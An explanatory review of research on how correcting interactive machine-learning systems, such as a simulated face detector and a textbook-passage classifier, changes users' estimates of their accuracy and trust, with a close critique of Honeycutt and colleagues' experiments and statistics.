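# How asking users to correct or question an AI system affects their picture of its accuracy

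## What users do in interactive AI systems, and how their understanding is measured

Photo programs that sort pictures by who is in them usually let users fix wrong names. Suppose a user spends an evening going through a few hundred pictures. She retypes the name where the program has confused two cousins, draws a box around a face it missed, and leaves the rest alone. Her corrections give the program better labels to learn from. She also forms an opinion of the program, which may not match how often it was right, because she only glanced at the correct labels but needed several clicks to fix each wrong one. Does fixing errors give her a more accurate picture of the program than just looking through the albums would, or a less accurate one?

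Researchers who have tested how correcting an AI system affects users' picture of its accuracy disagree. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) found in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* that people who corrected a face detector thought it less accurate than people who only marked its outputs right or wrong. Others found no such difference, or found that correcting a system helped people understand it.

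### Ways of correcting a system

The evening with the photo program is an example of interactive machine learning, in which a person repeatedly reviews a model's outputs and gives input meant to change the model. According to *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014), Fails and Olsen introduced the term to research on human-computer interaction in 2003. Their program, Crayons, separated the foreground of an image from its background. The user painted a few strokes over each, Crayons classified the whole image, and the user painted again wherever it was wrong. In ordinary machine learning, specialists gather data, retrain the model, and return later with one that may be very different. In interactive machine learning, the model changes immediately, and each change is small and affects only one aspect of it. The most familiar examples are film and music recommenders that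 let users like or dislike items.

Most Crayons users said that, while working, they looked for the parts of the image that the program had got wrong. The task called for this, since painting over correct regions would have gained them little. It is also an early hint of error salience, which is how strongly a system's errors stand out in a user's attention and memory compared with its successes.

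Corrective feedback marks an output as wrong and supplies the right one. Instance-level feedback, such as retyping a cousin's name, corrects one prediction, and the program must infer what follows for the others. Feature-level feedback specifies which words or other features should matter to the model. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with an email classifier. A user can label a colleague's message about baseball as personal, or she can change how much weight the classifier gives to particular words. Changing the weights requires some idea of how the classifier works, so it is harder for her and probably teaches her more.

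In a mixed-initiative system, both the person and the machine can start an action, a question or a correction. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gives twelve principles for designing such systems and a working example, LookOut. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. Depending on that estimate and on the benefits and drawbacks of acting, it did nothing, asked the user, or went ahead. To schedule a meeting, it searched the email for a proposed time, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, which the user could then edit. The threshold for acting was the probability at which the expected benefit of a wanted appointment equaled the expected harm of an unwanted one. Users therefore saw and corrected only the guesses that passed the threshold, and had to notice for themselves the meetings that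 LookOut had passed over.

In explanatory interactive learning, the model shows the reasons for its outputs, and users correct those reasons as well as the answers. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) proposed the method, and *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) split it into four steps. For the photo sorter, the steps would be as follows.

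1. Select. The program picks a picture that nobody has labelled yet, at random or by some rule. If the model itself chooses, often taking the items it is least sure of, the method is active learning.
2. Explain. The program shows the name it predicts and, with it, the grounds for the prediction, for instance by highlighting the part of the picture that counted most.
3. Obtain. The user checks both, and corrects the name, the highlighted region or neither.
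4. Revise. The program adds the corrected picture to its training data, fits the model again, and returns to the first step until the budget of questions runs out or the model is good enough.

Teso and Kersting distinguish three cases at the third step. If the name and the reason are both right, the user does nothing. If the name is wrong, she supplies the right one. The third case, which is new, is a right name for a wrong reason, for example if the program recognised one cousin by his red coat. She then marks the coat as irrelevant, and the program makes copies of the picture with a different coat but the same name, and trains on those too.

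All of her corrections address flaws, including some that had not yet produced a wrong name. Making these corrections could lower her estimate of the program's accuracy while improving her understanding of how it works, so it matters what an experimenter measures.

### Why designers ask for corrections

The plainest reason to ask users for corrections is to improve the model. Labels are often scarce or expensive, data drift after a system goes into use, and the people who use it every day may be the first to notice. Correcting a model's explanations can also remove faults that more labels would not. Friedrich and colleagues trained models on images with a small decoy square that gave away the answer, then tested them on images where the square was no help. On handwritten digits, an uncorrected model scored 78.9%, and six correction methods raised this to between 96.6% and 99.1%. On a harder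 set of clothing images, the uncorrected model scored 58.3%; the best method reached 89.4%, and one method brought no improvement. None of the methods raised accuracy on a set of skin-lesion photographs. These results concern the models and don't show what the people who supply corrections come to believe.

Control is another reason. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, review earlier work in which users preferred systems they could adjust and were more willing to use them, though overly complex controls tired people and made them engage less. Designers also hope that interaction will help users understand the system. Teso and colleagues argue that users can come to understand a model's logic by seeing its reasons, changing something and watching the result. They point to explanatory debugging, in which people inspect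 and adjust the words that a classifier relies on. Interaction without explanation may instead leave users understanding less. Amershi and colleagues describe an experiment by Cakmak and others in which a robot constantly asked questions of the people teaching it, and some of them reported losing track of what they were teaching.

In a working product, it is hard to tell why people prefer an adjustable system. They may value the control, or their corrections may have made the system more accurate. Many experimenters avoid this problem by using a simulated system. They fix its outputs in advance, and participants believe it is a working or updating model. Everyone sees the same successes and errors whatever they do, so a difference in opinion can't come from a difference in performance. The drawback is that the corrections have no effect, and a participant may notice.

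### Measuring what a user believes about a system

A mental model is a user's idea of what a system does, how it does it and where it fails. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Measures for explainable AI*, warn that mental models are rarely complete or consistent, and that people tend to overrate their understanding of complicated systems. Asking users whether they understand a system is therefore not very useful, so researchers mostly use three less direct measures.

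The simplest measure is perceived accuracy, the user's estimate of how often the system is right, given as a percentage or on a rating scale. In experiments by Honeycutt and colleagues, participants gave a percentage after each round of images. For their 2026 paper, the researchers asked for a best guess and told participants not to count. Asking after every round also helps to reveal an order effect, a change in judgement caused by the order in which successes and errors appear.

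An estimate means little until someone compares it with the truth. The signed estimation error does this:

signed estimation error = perceived accuracy − actual accuracy

If a system is right 80% of the time and a user estimates 70%, the user's error is 70 − 80 = −10 percentage points. The sign is useful because it shows whether the user underestimates (−) or overestimates (+) the system's accuracy. But averaging signed errors can hide how wrong users are, since errors of +15 and −15 average to zero even though both users are off by 15 points.

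"Actual accuracy" can mean the accuracy of the system as a whole or its accuracy on the cases a person saw. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of trust in skin-cancer detection, compared people's answers with both. The two can differ a lot when someone sees only a few dozen outputs, or when active learning has selected the hard cases.

Correcting a system can lower users' estimates of its accuracy and bring them closer to the truth. Suppose people who only look through the albums estimate that the 80% sorter is 92% accurate, while people who correct it estimate 83%. Correcting has lowered the estimate by nine points and reduced the error from +12 to +3. If the estimates had been 80% and 71%, the same nine-point drop would have made an accurate estimate wrong. The difference between the two groups gives the direction of the effect, but we need the system's actual accuracy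 to judge whether the effect did harm. Overestimation does occur in practice. Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2020), in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, cite work by Ribeiro and others in which people overestimated an image classifier until they saw explanations of its outputs.

A percentage estimate of accuracy also doesn't show whether a user knows where the errors fall. The owner of the photo program might put its accuracy at exactly 80% and still not know that it mixes up the cousins. Prediction tasks test this knowledge by showing users new cases and asking what the system will output, or whether it will fail. Hoffman and colleagues recommend asking for a confidence rating and a reason with each prediction, and Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, suggest interviews afterwards. These additional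 questions help distinguish lucky guesses from sound understanding.

The scoring method can also affect what a study finds, because right-or-wrong scoring counts a near miss the same as a wild guess. In *Loss in Value*, Hamid, Dodge and colleagues (2025) had 69 people predict 17 moves by a program that played an enlarged form of tic-tac-toe. Each person saw one of two versions of the program's explanations. When the researchers scored predictions as right or wrong, there was a visible difference between the two groups on only one move. When they scored each prediction by how much worse the program rated the predicted move than the move it chose, differences appeared on six.

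The third measure is the trust questionnaire. Honeycutt and colleagues adopt Lee and See's definition of trust, which is roughly the attitude that an agent will help a person reach her goals when the situation is uncertain and she has something to lose. Trust is distinct from a person's picture of how a system works but depends partly on it, and Honeycutt and colleagues cite evidence that people's estimates of accuracy directly affect trust. In their questionnaire, participants rate three statements from one to seven: the system performs reliably, its outputs match those of a highly competent person, and it is easy to follow what the system does. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) uses a different three-item scale, which covers whether people could trust the tool, felt confident in it and found it reliable. Only the first scale includes how easy the system is to follow, which is closer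 to understanding than to trust, so studies that disagree about "trust" may have measured different things.

### Trust, reliance and what mistakes about them cost

Reliance refers to users' behaviour, specifically how often they follow the system. A common measure is the share of all decisions in which the user agrees with the system. This share can mislead on its own, because someone who accepts 80 of 100 labels from the photo sorter may have rejected the 20 wrong ones or 20 correct ones. Some researchers therefore count agreement with wrong outputs separately.

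Under-trust is trusting a system less than its performance warrants, and over-trust is trusting it more. Honeycutt and colleagues (2020) described a case of under-trust in which train operators disabled automated alarms they did not trust, and accidents rose significantly. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) reported a possible case of over-trust in *From Use to Oversight*. They asked 48 people to write a cover letter with an AI writing assistant whose suggestions sometimes contained planted spelling and grammar errors. One group watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the other watched a video that also explained how it worked. People who saw the fuller explanation understood the assistant better and found it easier to use, but they also tended to accept more of the flawed suggestions, and their letters contained more grammatical errors. The researchers think over-trust may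 be the reason.

Their experiment was between-subjects, so each participant used only one version of the system and the researchers compared the groups. An effect size measures how large the difference between groups is, for example as a multiple of the typical spread of individual scores (Cohen's d) or as the share of the total variation in scores that the difference accounts for (eta squared). A large effect size from a few people is weak evidence, as Rismani and colleagues found. Their pilot study, with eight participants, gave an effect size of 0.83 in the opposite direction: 11% of the suggestions accepted by people who had seen the fuller explanation contained errors, compared with 22% for the other participants.

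## Correcting face detections: the 2020 experiment

In the 2020 experiment by Honeycutt and colleagues, people corrected a simulated face detector, but their corrections had no effect on it. The researchers expected that making corrections would change people's opinions of the detector, for better or worse depending on whether it seemed to improve. They based this on research into how people respond when a group or organisation asks for their views.

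### Being heard and being ignored

*Building Commitment, Attachment, and Trust in Strategic Decision-Making Teams* (Korsgaard, Schweiger and Sapienza, 1995) describes an experiment with existing management teams. The researchers varied how decisions were made, and looked at whether members' input was considered and how much it influenced the result. Both affected how fair members thought the procedure was. Members who thought it fairer were more committed to the decision, more attached to the group and more trusting of its leader, although perceived fairness explained only part of the effect. Psychologists call the benefit of having a say the voice effect.

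Honeycutt and colleagues also drew on work from 1996 by Van den Bos and others, who found that people trusted a decision procedure more when they could contribute to it. Honeycutt and colleagues note that in both studies, asking for input and then ignoring it reduced trust. De Vries, Jehn and Terwel (2012), in *When Employees Stop Talking and Start Fighting*, later called this "pseudo voice", in which managers invite opinions they have no intention of considering. They proposed that the invitation is especially likely to do harm when employees realize this.

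Applied to a face detector, this research predicts that people who correct the detector and then see it improve will feel that their input counted, and will trust it more than people who were never asked. If the detector stays the same or gets worse, they should feel ignored and trust it less. To test both predictions, the researchers needed some detectors that improved and some that didn't.

### Ninety images, eighteen errors

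The researchers marked faces in photographs with boxes they made by hand, but participants believed a face detector had drawn them. About half of the errors were boxes around things that weren't faces, and the rest were faces with no box. Each participant reviewed three rounds of 30 images. In each round, 20 images showed people and 10 showed things like animals or empty scenery.

The researchers recruited 157 people and excluded four. They divided the remaining 153 in two ways (a 2×3 design), making six groups of about 25 people each.

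The first difference between groups was whether participants only checked the detector or also corrected it. Everyone judged whether the output for each image was right or wrong. The researchers told the checkers that their answers were for quality control. The correctors also had to fix each error, by clicking an X to delete a false box or dragging the mouse to draw a missing one. The researchers told them that the model would learn from these corrections between rounds. To make this believable, the researchers added a 45-second pause before the next round, supposedly while the system updated.

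The second division was in how accuracy changed. For a third of the participants it rose from round to round, for a third it stayed at 80%, and for a third it fell. Everyone saw 18 errors in 90 images, so overall accuracy was 80% in all six groups. With constant accuracy there were six errors in each round. With rising accuracy, more of the 18 came early, and with falling accuracy more came late. (Whether early errors do more damage than late ones is a separate question, which other experiments address.)

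After each round, participants estimated the detector's accuracy as a percentage. The researchers made the rounds long enough that people couldn't remember how many outputs had been right. At the end, participants rated how the detector had changed and how much they trusted it.

### Lower estimates and lower trust

Correctors thought the detector was less accurate than checkers did (F(1,147) = 6.99, effect size 0.035) and trusted it less (F = 7.61, effect size 0.049). F compares the difference between groups with the variation within each group. If correcting had no effect, F values this high would occur in fewer than one experiment in a hundred.

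The effects are modest. Whether a person corrected or only checked accounts for about 3.5% of the variation in accuracy estimates and about 5% of the variation in trust. The difference in trust is a little under half of the typical spread of scores within a group (a Cohen's d of roughly 0.45). If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen corrector would be less trusting than a randomly chosen checker about 62 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect. A designer who collects corrections from thousands of users might well care about a shift of this size, but it is little help in predicting what any one user thinks.

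The accuracy and trust results are also not independent enough to count as two separate confirmations. One of the three trust statements is that the system performs reliably, and someone who has just estimated its accuracy at 70% will probably rate that statement lower than someone who estimated 80%.

These results fit the second half of the prediction, since correctors whose detector failed to improve did trust it less, but they don't fit the first half. Honeycutt and colleagues concluded that correcting lowered trust and perceived accuracy "regardless of whether the system accuracy improved". Inattention is an unlikely reason, because participants still noticed whether the detector was getting better or worse. In the rising condition, people corrected the detector, believed it was learning, saw it improve, and apparently gave it no extra credit.

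Groups of about 25 are small, however, for a claim as strong as "regardless." Testing whether correcting does less damage when a system improves means comparing the gap between correctors and checkers when accuracy rises with the same gap when it doesn't. Each gap rests on about 50 people. An experiment of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the gaps only if that difference is at least about 1.1 times the typical spread of scores, more than twice the average effect of correcting. If seeing an improvement had cancelled half the loss of trust, the experiment would probably have missed it. The experiment gives better evidence against the stronger claim that seeing their corrections improve the system makes correctors clearly more trusting than checkers, because that would have required a large reversal.

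Another possible reason the voice effect didn't carry over is that participants had no personal stake in their corrections. In the management teams, part of the benefit came from members feeling fairly treated when their views were considered. A participant who deletes a box from around a lamp is reporting a fact that anyone could check, so she has little reason to feel fairly treated if the detector makes fewer errors in the next round.

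### Why correcting might make errors stand out

Honeycutt and colleagues proposed a different explanation, error salience. When the detector was right, a corrector only had to click once. When it was wrong, she also had to find and delete the faulty box, or find the missed face and draw a box around it. Errors therefore took more of her time and effort. When she later estimated the detector's accuracy without having kept count, errors came to mind more easily than successes, so she overestimated how often the detector had been wrong. This is an example of availability bias, the tendency to judge how often something happens by how easily examples come to mind.

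The researchers didn't put this into numbers, but a simple calculation, which is not theirs, shows how strong the effect would have to be. Suppose a person weighs each error w times as heavily as each success. The detector was right 72 times and wrong 18 times, so:

perceived accuracy = 72 / (72 + 18w)

If errors and successes weigh the same (w = 1), the estimate is 80%, which is correct. If an error weighs one and a half times as much as a success, the estimate falls to 73%, and if it weighs twice as much, to 67%. A weight of two is plausible. A corrector makes 90 judgements and at least 18 repairs, and with 18, 36 of her 108 actions concern errors. If she remembers every action equally well, errors make up a third of what she remembers.

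The same formula can be applied to systems that are more or less accurate than this one:

| Weight of an error (w) | Estimate when actual accuracy is 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| 1.5 | 61% | 73% | 86% |
| 2 | 54% | 67% | 82% |

The values in each row rise from left to right, so a person who gives errors too much weight will still see that a system is improving but will put its accuracy too low at every stage. This agrees with what Honeycutt and colleagues found. The underestimate also shrinks as the system improves. With a weight of 1.5, it is nine points at 70% accuracy and four points at 90%. If error salience works roughly like this, the gap between correctors and checkers should be widest in the rounds with the most errors, and narrow in a product that is nearly always right.

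### Other differences between the groups

Error salience is a plausible explanation, but the experiment didn't test it directly. Honeycutt and colleagues measured participants' opinions of the detector, not what they paid attention to or remembered. They could have shown participants some of the images afterwards and asked which ones they recognised. If the explanation is right, correctors should be better than checkers at remembering errors but no better at remembering successes, and the people who remember the most errors should give the lowest estimates of accuracy.

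Without such a test, we can't rule out other causes of the correctors' lower opinion. They differed from the checkers in at least four ways: they redrew boxes, did more work, waited between rounds, and believed that the model was learning from them. Because all four varied together, the experiment can show that the combination lowered estimates and trust, but not which part of it did.

Belief in learning could have mattered in two ways. If you tell someone that a model will learn from her corrections, you imply that it is unfinished, which may be enough to lower her opinion before she has seen a single face. It also raises expectations. Someone who has carefully repaired a round of images may expect far fewer errors in the next one, and be disappointed even by a detector that improves. This would explain why the rising condition brought no extra trust, without any appeal to memory. (In 2026,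 Honeycutt and colleagues separated belief in updating from the redrawing of boxes, which answers part of this objection.)

The effect of the extra work is harder to separate from error salience, because the error-salience explanation is itself partly about work. But the work could also lower ratings by irritating people. Someone who has spent several minutes dragging boxes around and then watched a progress message for 45 seconds may rate the system poorly on everything, including accuracy, even if they remember its errors and successes in the right proportion.

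An experimenter could distinguish irritation from error salience by having participants trace the outline of every face that the detector found correctly, and letting them dismiss errors with one click. If irritation is the cause, their estimates should still fall, perhaps further than before, because there are four times as many successes as errors. Estimates should rise if error salience is the cause, because successes would now be more memorable. If each success weighed twice as much as an error, the formula would give 144 / (144 + 18), or 89%, and people would overestimate the detector's accuracy.

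A third possibility is that correctors looked more carefully. Checkers can glance at a photograph of a crowd, decide it seems fine, and miss the one face without a box, whereas correctors have to search the image to repair it. When Honeycutt and colleagues reused some of the 2020 data in their 2026 paper, they required participants to have judged at least 75% of the errors and 75% of the correct outputs correctly. Someone who met that standard could still overlook four of the 18 errors, and would then think the detector was right 76 times out of 90, or 84%. If checkers overlooked more errors than correctors did, that alone would raise their estimates, and the correctors would have the more accurate picture of the detector. The researchers recorded every judgement, so they could check whether the two groups caught the same number of errors.

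### Whether the lower estimate was a worse one

Correctors gave lower estimates than checkers, but their estimates were less accurate only if the checkers' estimates were already close to the system's actual accuracy of 80%, or below it. For example, correcting would have made estimates less accurate if checkers averaged 80% and correctors 74%, but more accurate if checkers averaged 86% and correctors 80%.

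In their 2026 paper, Honeycutt and colleagues describe the correctors of 2020 as having "underestimated system accuracy". The published statistics don't settle whether this is right. The researchers analysed signed estimation errors, meaning each estimate minus the system's actual accuracy. Because actual accuracy averaged 80% for every participant, subtracting it lowers everyone's average by the same amount and leaves the difference between the groups unchanged. The raw estimates would therefore have given the same F of 6.99. This result shows that the two groups' estimates differed, but not which group was closer to the truth.

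To answer that, we need each group's average estimate, and its uncertainty, to compare with 80%. The paper shows the estimates in a chart but doesn't give the averages in its text, and the effect size gives only a rough idea of the gap between them. If estimates within a group typically varied by 15 points, which is a guess, the correctors averaged about six points lower than the checkers. If the checkers were exactly right, the correctors averaged about 74%, which in the formula above means that an error weighed about 1.4 times as much as a success. If the checkers instead averaged 86%, the correctors averaged about 80% and had no bias.

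Trust has no such benchmark, because nobody can say what score on a seven-point scale a detector with 80% accuracy deserves. The lower ratings alone therefore don't show that correctors trusted the detector too little. To find out whether they relied on it too little, the researchers would have needed to let participants choose whether to use its output and reward them for choosing well. Participants in this experiment reviewed the detector's output but never had to use it for anything.

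The setting also limits the result. A missing box around a face is an obvious error that almost everyone would fix in the same way. The detector was wrong on one image in five, often enough to make correcting it a chore. The session was short, and the participants had no history with the system. Someone who spends several years correcting the names of relatives in her own photo album, and sees the program gradually stop confusing them, might judge its accuracy quite differently.

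### Possible remedies

Honeycutt and colleagues suggested several ways for designers to collect feedback without lowering users' opinion of a system. They did not test these suggestions in this study, and each one depends on an assumption about why users' opinion fell.

One option is to collect feedback implicitly, by having the system learn from what users do anyway. Recommender systems commonly do this, for example by recording when a viewer abandons a film after ten minutes. If the extra time and effort users spend on errors cause the problem, implicit feedback should avoid most of it. But behaviour is ambiguous. The viewer may have disliked the film or fallen asleep, whereas a redrawn box shows exactly what was wrong and where.

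Another approach is to make feedback optional. Users would then correct only the errors that bother them, so they would spend less time on errors overall. But those are probably the errors they find most striking, which may be the ones that affect their opinion most. Optional feedback also complicates research, because people who already think poorly of a system may be either more likely or less likely to correct it.

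The researchers also suggested explaining to users why the system produced an output. An explanation might make an error look like an understandable slip, or give users something to think about when the system is right. But in their later paper, Honeycutt and colleagues cite evidence that people underestimate a system's accuracy when its explanations mean little to them, and that explanations can reduce or worsen users' biases.

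The last suggestion is to warn users about the bias. This takes little effort, since a designer could add a sentence saying that people who correct errors tend to remember them too well. But the warning could mislead the users who read it. It might make correctors' estimates more accurate if they underestimate the system by six points. If their estimates were already accurate and the checkers' were too high, the warning would persuade correctors to raise them anyway. A designer who knows the system's accuracy could avoid this by telling users the figure instead.

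## Repeating the experiment with faces and with words

In the 2020 experiment, the same people redrew boxes around faces and believed that the detector was learning from them, so either the redrawing or the belief could have lowered their opinion of the detector. In their 2026 paper, Honeycutt and colleagues report a second face experiment that separates these two possible causes. They also ran two experiments with a program that sorted passages from textbooks, to test whether correcting a system has the same effect when people can reasonably disagree about the right correction.

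### Redrawing boxes and believing that the model learns

The new face experiment used the same task as in 2020, but the researchers dropped the versions in which accuracy rose or fell. The detector was right 80% of the time in every round. Some participants only judged whether each output was right, and others also redrew the boxes when it was wrong. In each group, the researchers told some people that the model would update between rounds and gave them the same pauses as in 2020. They told the rest that their answers were for quality control. The analysis covers 107 people, who took about 11 minutes on average.

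The researchers expected redrawing boxes to lower people's opinion of the detector, and they expected it to make no difference whether people believed the model learned from their corrections. Whether a photograph contains a face is a matter of fact, so someone who adds a missing box isn't teaching the model her own way of seeing things, even if the model learns from her.

Believing that the detector updated made no significant difference to estimated accuracy (F(1,103) = 0.17), to trust, or to how much people thought the detector had changed. This counts against the idea that people who corrected the detector in the 2020 study were disappointed because they had expected it to learn, but doesn't rule it out. The difference in estimated accuracy was only about 0.08 standard deviations, but with 107 people the margin of error is nearly 0.4 either way, which is almost as large as the effect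 of correcting in 2020.

Some participants may not have believed that the model was learning from their feedback. Those who were told about the updates rated the statement "The system correctly uses my feedback" 4.71 on average on a scale from one to seven, with a standard deviation of 1.56. If the answers roughly followed a bell curve, about a fifth of these people disagreed with the statement and almost another quarter were neutral. Some could also have disagreed because they thought the model was using their corrections badly. The experiment therefore measured the effect of telling people that a model learns, which is probably weaker than the effect of convincing them.

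### The abstract and the statistics

According to the paper's abstract, giving feedback in the face task lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, whether or not the system improved. The statistics for the new face experiment support this claim less strongly than the 2020 results did.

| Correctors compared with checkers | 2020 (153 people) | 2026 (107 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated accuracy | Lower, F = 6.99 | No significant difference, F = 3.71 |
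| Trust | Lower, F = 7.61 | No significant difference |
| Perceived change over the session | No significant difference | More negative, F = 3.95 |

The claim that improvement made no difference comes from Honeycutt and colleagues, who put it in almost the same words in their 2020 abstract. It can't come from any of the three 2026 experiments, because the system's accuracy never changed in them.

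The accuracy result falls just short of statistical significance. Researchers usually call a result significant if p, the probability of a difference at least that large when there is no real effect, is below 0.05. The paper gives p = 0.050, but an F of 3.71 with this many participants corresponds to a p of about 0.057. F would have had to reach 3.93 to be significant. The result for perceived change, which the paper presents as the experiment's main finding, had an F about 0.02 above that threshold.

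Redrawing may still have affected estimates, even though the result narrowly missed statistical significance. The gap between correctors and checkers was about 0.43 times the typical spread in 2020 and only slightly smaller, about 0.37 times, in the new experiment. An experiment with 107 people would fail to detect a true effect of the 2020 size about four times in ten. Redrawing may also have affected trust, but the paper gives no F value for trust, so we can't tell how close that result came to significance.

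There is reason to doubt the difference in perceived change. After the last round, participants rated on a five-point scale how the detector had changed, and correctors gave more negative ratings than checkers. But everyone had also estimated the detector's accuracy after each round. If correctors saw a steeper decline, their estimates should have fallen more from round to round than the checkers' did, and the researchers found no significant evidence that they had. The difference could also be due to chance. The researchers compared correctors and checkers on three outcomes, and if the tests were independent and redrawing had no effect on any of them, at least one would still come out significant about one time in seven.

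Honeycutt and colleagues read the result as support for error salience, since opinions varied with what people did and not with what they had heard about updates. But in its simplest form, error salience predicts that people who correct the system will give lower accuracy estimates in every round. It predicts that they will see a decline only if they remember errors from earlier rounds and add them to the new ones.

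### Old and new participants in one experiment

The researchers reused their 2020 data for two of the four groups: people who only judged the outputs and heard nothing about updates, and people who redrew boxes and believed in the updates. They recruited new participants only for the other two. Each 2020 group had about 25 people, so roughly half of the 107 participants had already contributed to the earlier result, and the experiment is not an independent replication. If the people who redrew boxes in 2020 happened to be unusually critical, for example, they would push the 2026 comparison in the same direction as the earlier one.

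Combining the samples could also mislead in another way, because the new participants may differ from the old ones. Suppose that redrawing lowers estimates by six points, that belief in updating has no effect, and that the new participants happen to be four points more generous. The averages would then look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Not told of updates | Told of updates |
|---|---|---|
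| Only judged outputs | 80% (old) | 84% (new) |
| Also redrew boxes | 78% (new) | 74% (old) |

The average is 82% for people who only judged and 76% for people who redrew, which gives the correct difference of six points. Both columns average 79%, which is also correct because belief has no effect here. The extra generosity cancels out because every row and every column contains one old group and one new one.

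The error doesn't cancel out if we ask whether redrawing matters more to people who believe in the updates. Redrawing seems to lower perceived accuracy by two points among people who weren't told of updates and by ten points among those who were. A reader of this table would conclude that believing in the updates makes redrawing five times as harmful, when the belief makes no difference.

Statisticians call two effects confounded when researchers can't separate them using the data. *Blocking and Confounding in 2k Design* (2021), a set of Purdue University lecture notes, covers the same layout. It shows that the same formula gives both the difference between the two batches and the interaction, which is the extent to which one factor changes the effect of the other. When researchers must divide an experiment between batches, the notes recommend giving up the estimate of the interaction because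 this does the least damage.

The researchers' two main comparisons are therefore fair, as long as old and new participants differ by about the same amount in every group. But the lack of a significant interaction is weak evidence that there is none, because an opposite difference between the samples could hide a real one. It is therefore still unclear whether redrawing does most of its harm when people expect it to help. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, advise researchers to sample the groups they compare at the same time and to assign people to them at random. Recruiting all four groups afresh would have solved both problems.

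### Editing the reasons of a text classifier

For the text experiments, the researchers trained a Naive Bayes classifier to decide whether a passage came from a history or computer-science textbook. This simple kind of program combines the evidence from each word as if the words were independent. For each passage, it showed its answer, listed the five words that had contributed most to it, and highlighted those words in the text.

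The researchers gave the classifier faults that participants could correct. They trained it on only the first 70% of each book, so its vocabulary lacked words that appear only in the later chapters. This affected the history book most, which ran in chronological order. They also reversed the weights of three words, so the classifier treated "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" as signs of history.

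Participants reviewed three rounds of 15 passages, and the classifier labeled 12 correctly in each round. One group reviewed the classifier's output for quality control, with no suggestion that the classifier would change. Another corrected its answers and rated how relevant the five words were. A third group did the same and also edited the list of words, by clicking on words in the passage and putting the most important ones at the top. The researchers told both feedback groups that the classifier would update between rounds, but it never did.

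They ran the experiment with 144 crowd workers, who all saw the passages in the same order. They then repeated it with 94 computer-science students at the University of Florida, using every order of the three sets of passages equally often.

Feedback made no significant difference to any of the three outcomes in either experiment:

| Difference between the three groups | Crowd workers | Students |
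|---|---|---|
| Estimated accuracy | F = 0.95, p = 0.39 | F = 0.87, p = 0.42 |
| Relevance of the five words | F = 0.48, p = 0.62 | F = 0.85, p = 0.43 |
| Trust | F = 0.85, p = 0.43 | F = 1.51, p = 0.23 |

F averages about 1 when there is no real effect, so differences like these are what we would expect from chance. (The figures for the students' trust imply that the researchers analysed 104 people, which is the number they had before excluding ten for misjudging too many outputs. This probably changes little.)

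The experiments could still have missed a small effect. If editing the words lowered estimates by as much as redrawing boxes did in 2020, and merely correcting answers did nothing, the experiment with crowd workers would have missed the effect about four times in ten, and the one with students about six times in ten. Both would have missed it about one time in four. The low F values do favour the view that feedback had no effect. By a rough calculation, the two accuracy results together are five or six times as likely if feedback had no effect as if editing had an effect as large as the one in 2020. This is moderate evidence against an effect that large, but little evidence for or against one half the size.

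### Change in a system that stayed the same

In all three experiments, people thought the system's accuracy had changed when it hadn't. With faces, estimates were lower after the third round than after the first (F(2,206) = 11.88). With words, the crowd workers' estimates rose from each round to the next (F(2,274) = 99.33), and the students' estimates were higher after the third round than after the first (F(2,182) = 14.19). The trends were much the same whether or not people gave feedback.

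People in the quality-control group, who had heard nothing about updates, also saw an improvement, so hope that the updates were working can't explain the rise. With faces, even people who believed the detector was learning thought it had got worse.

Honeycutt and colleagues concluded from the students' results that the fixed order of passages hadn't caused the crowd workers' impression of improvement, but the order may have caused part of it. The round accounted for about 17% of the variation in the crowd workers' estimates but only 4.5% in the students', so the students' rise was about half as large relative to the spread of their estimates. Varying the order would shrink the rise in this way if the passages in the last round happened to make the classifier seem more accurate. The students may also have been harder to impress. The paper doesn't report a face experiment with varied order,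 so it isn't clear how much of the decline there depended on which photographs came last.

The researchers suggest that people who saw the five words gradually came to accept the classifier's reasoning, whereas errors in finding faces were too obvious to excuse. If so, people should have rated the five words as more relevant as their estimates of accuracy rose. The students did, but the crowd workers, whose estimates rose much more, hardly changed their ratings. The round accounted for about 1% of the variation in those ratings, and no two rounds differed significantly. Growing acceptance of the reasoning therefore can't be the main reason the crowd workers' estimates rose.

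A simpler possibility is that people began with the wrong expectations and then learned. Someone who expects a face detector to be nearly perfect will lower her estimate of its accuracy as she sees errors, while someone who doubts that a program can tell history from computer science will raise hers as it keeps getting passages right. Both estimates could be approaching the true 80%. The abstract instead describes growing under-trust with faces and growing over-trust with words. But participants filled in the trust questionnaire only once, at the end, so the experiments can't show that trust changed. The paper does chart the accuracy estimates, but it tests only whether they changed, not whether they moved towards 80% or away from it.

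### Repairing a system or shaping it

Honeycutt and colleagues think that redrawing boxes feels different from editing words. When people delete a box from around a lamp, they are fixing an obvious mistake, and each fix reminds them that the system makes mistakes. Deciding that "treaty" reveals more about a passage than "century" is a matter of opinion, and it may feel like teaching the system to think the way they do. The hypothesis could also explain why people in some other studies were more willing to use a system when they could adjust it to their judgement or preferences.

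The evidence for it is a contrast between one experiment in which feedback seemed to matter and two in which it didn't. Makin and Orban de Xivry warn against this kind of inference, because two nearly equal effects can produce one significant result and one nonsignificant result. Researchers have to test the difference between the effects directly. Here, even if editing words had no effect on estimates of accuracy, the effects in the two tasks would differ by 0.37 times the typical spread, with a margin of error of about 0.5 either way. Adding the rest of the 2020 participants shrinks the margin to about 0.4, which makes the contrast borderline.

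Even if the contrast is real, subjectivity may not be the cause. As the researchers acknowledge, they never varied subjectivity directly, and the text task gave people more explanation. A box shows where the detector found a face but not why, whereas the five words give some idea of how the classifier reached its answer. People who can see why a program made a mistake may judge the program less harshly.

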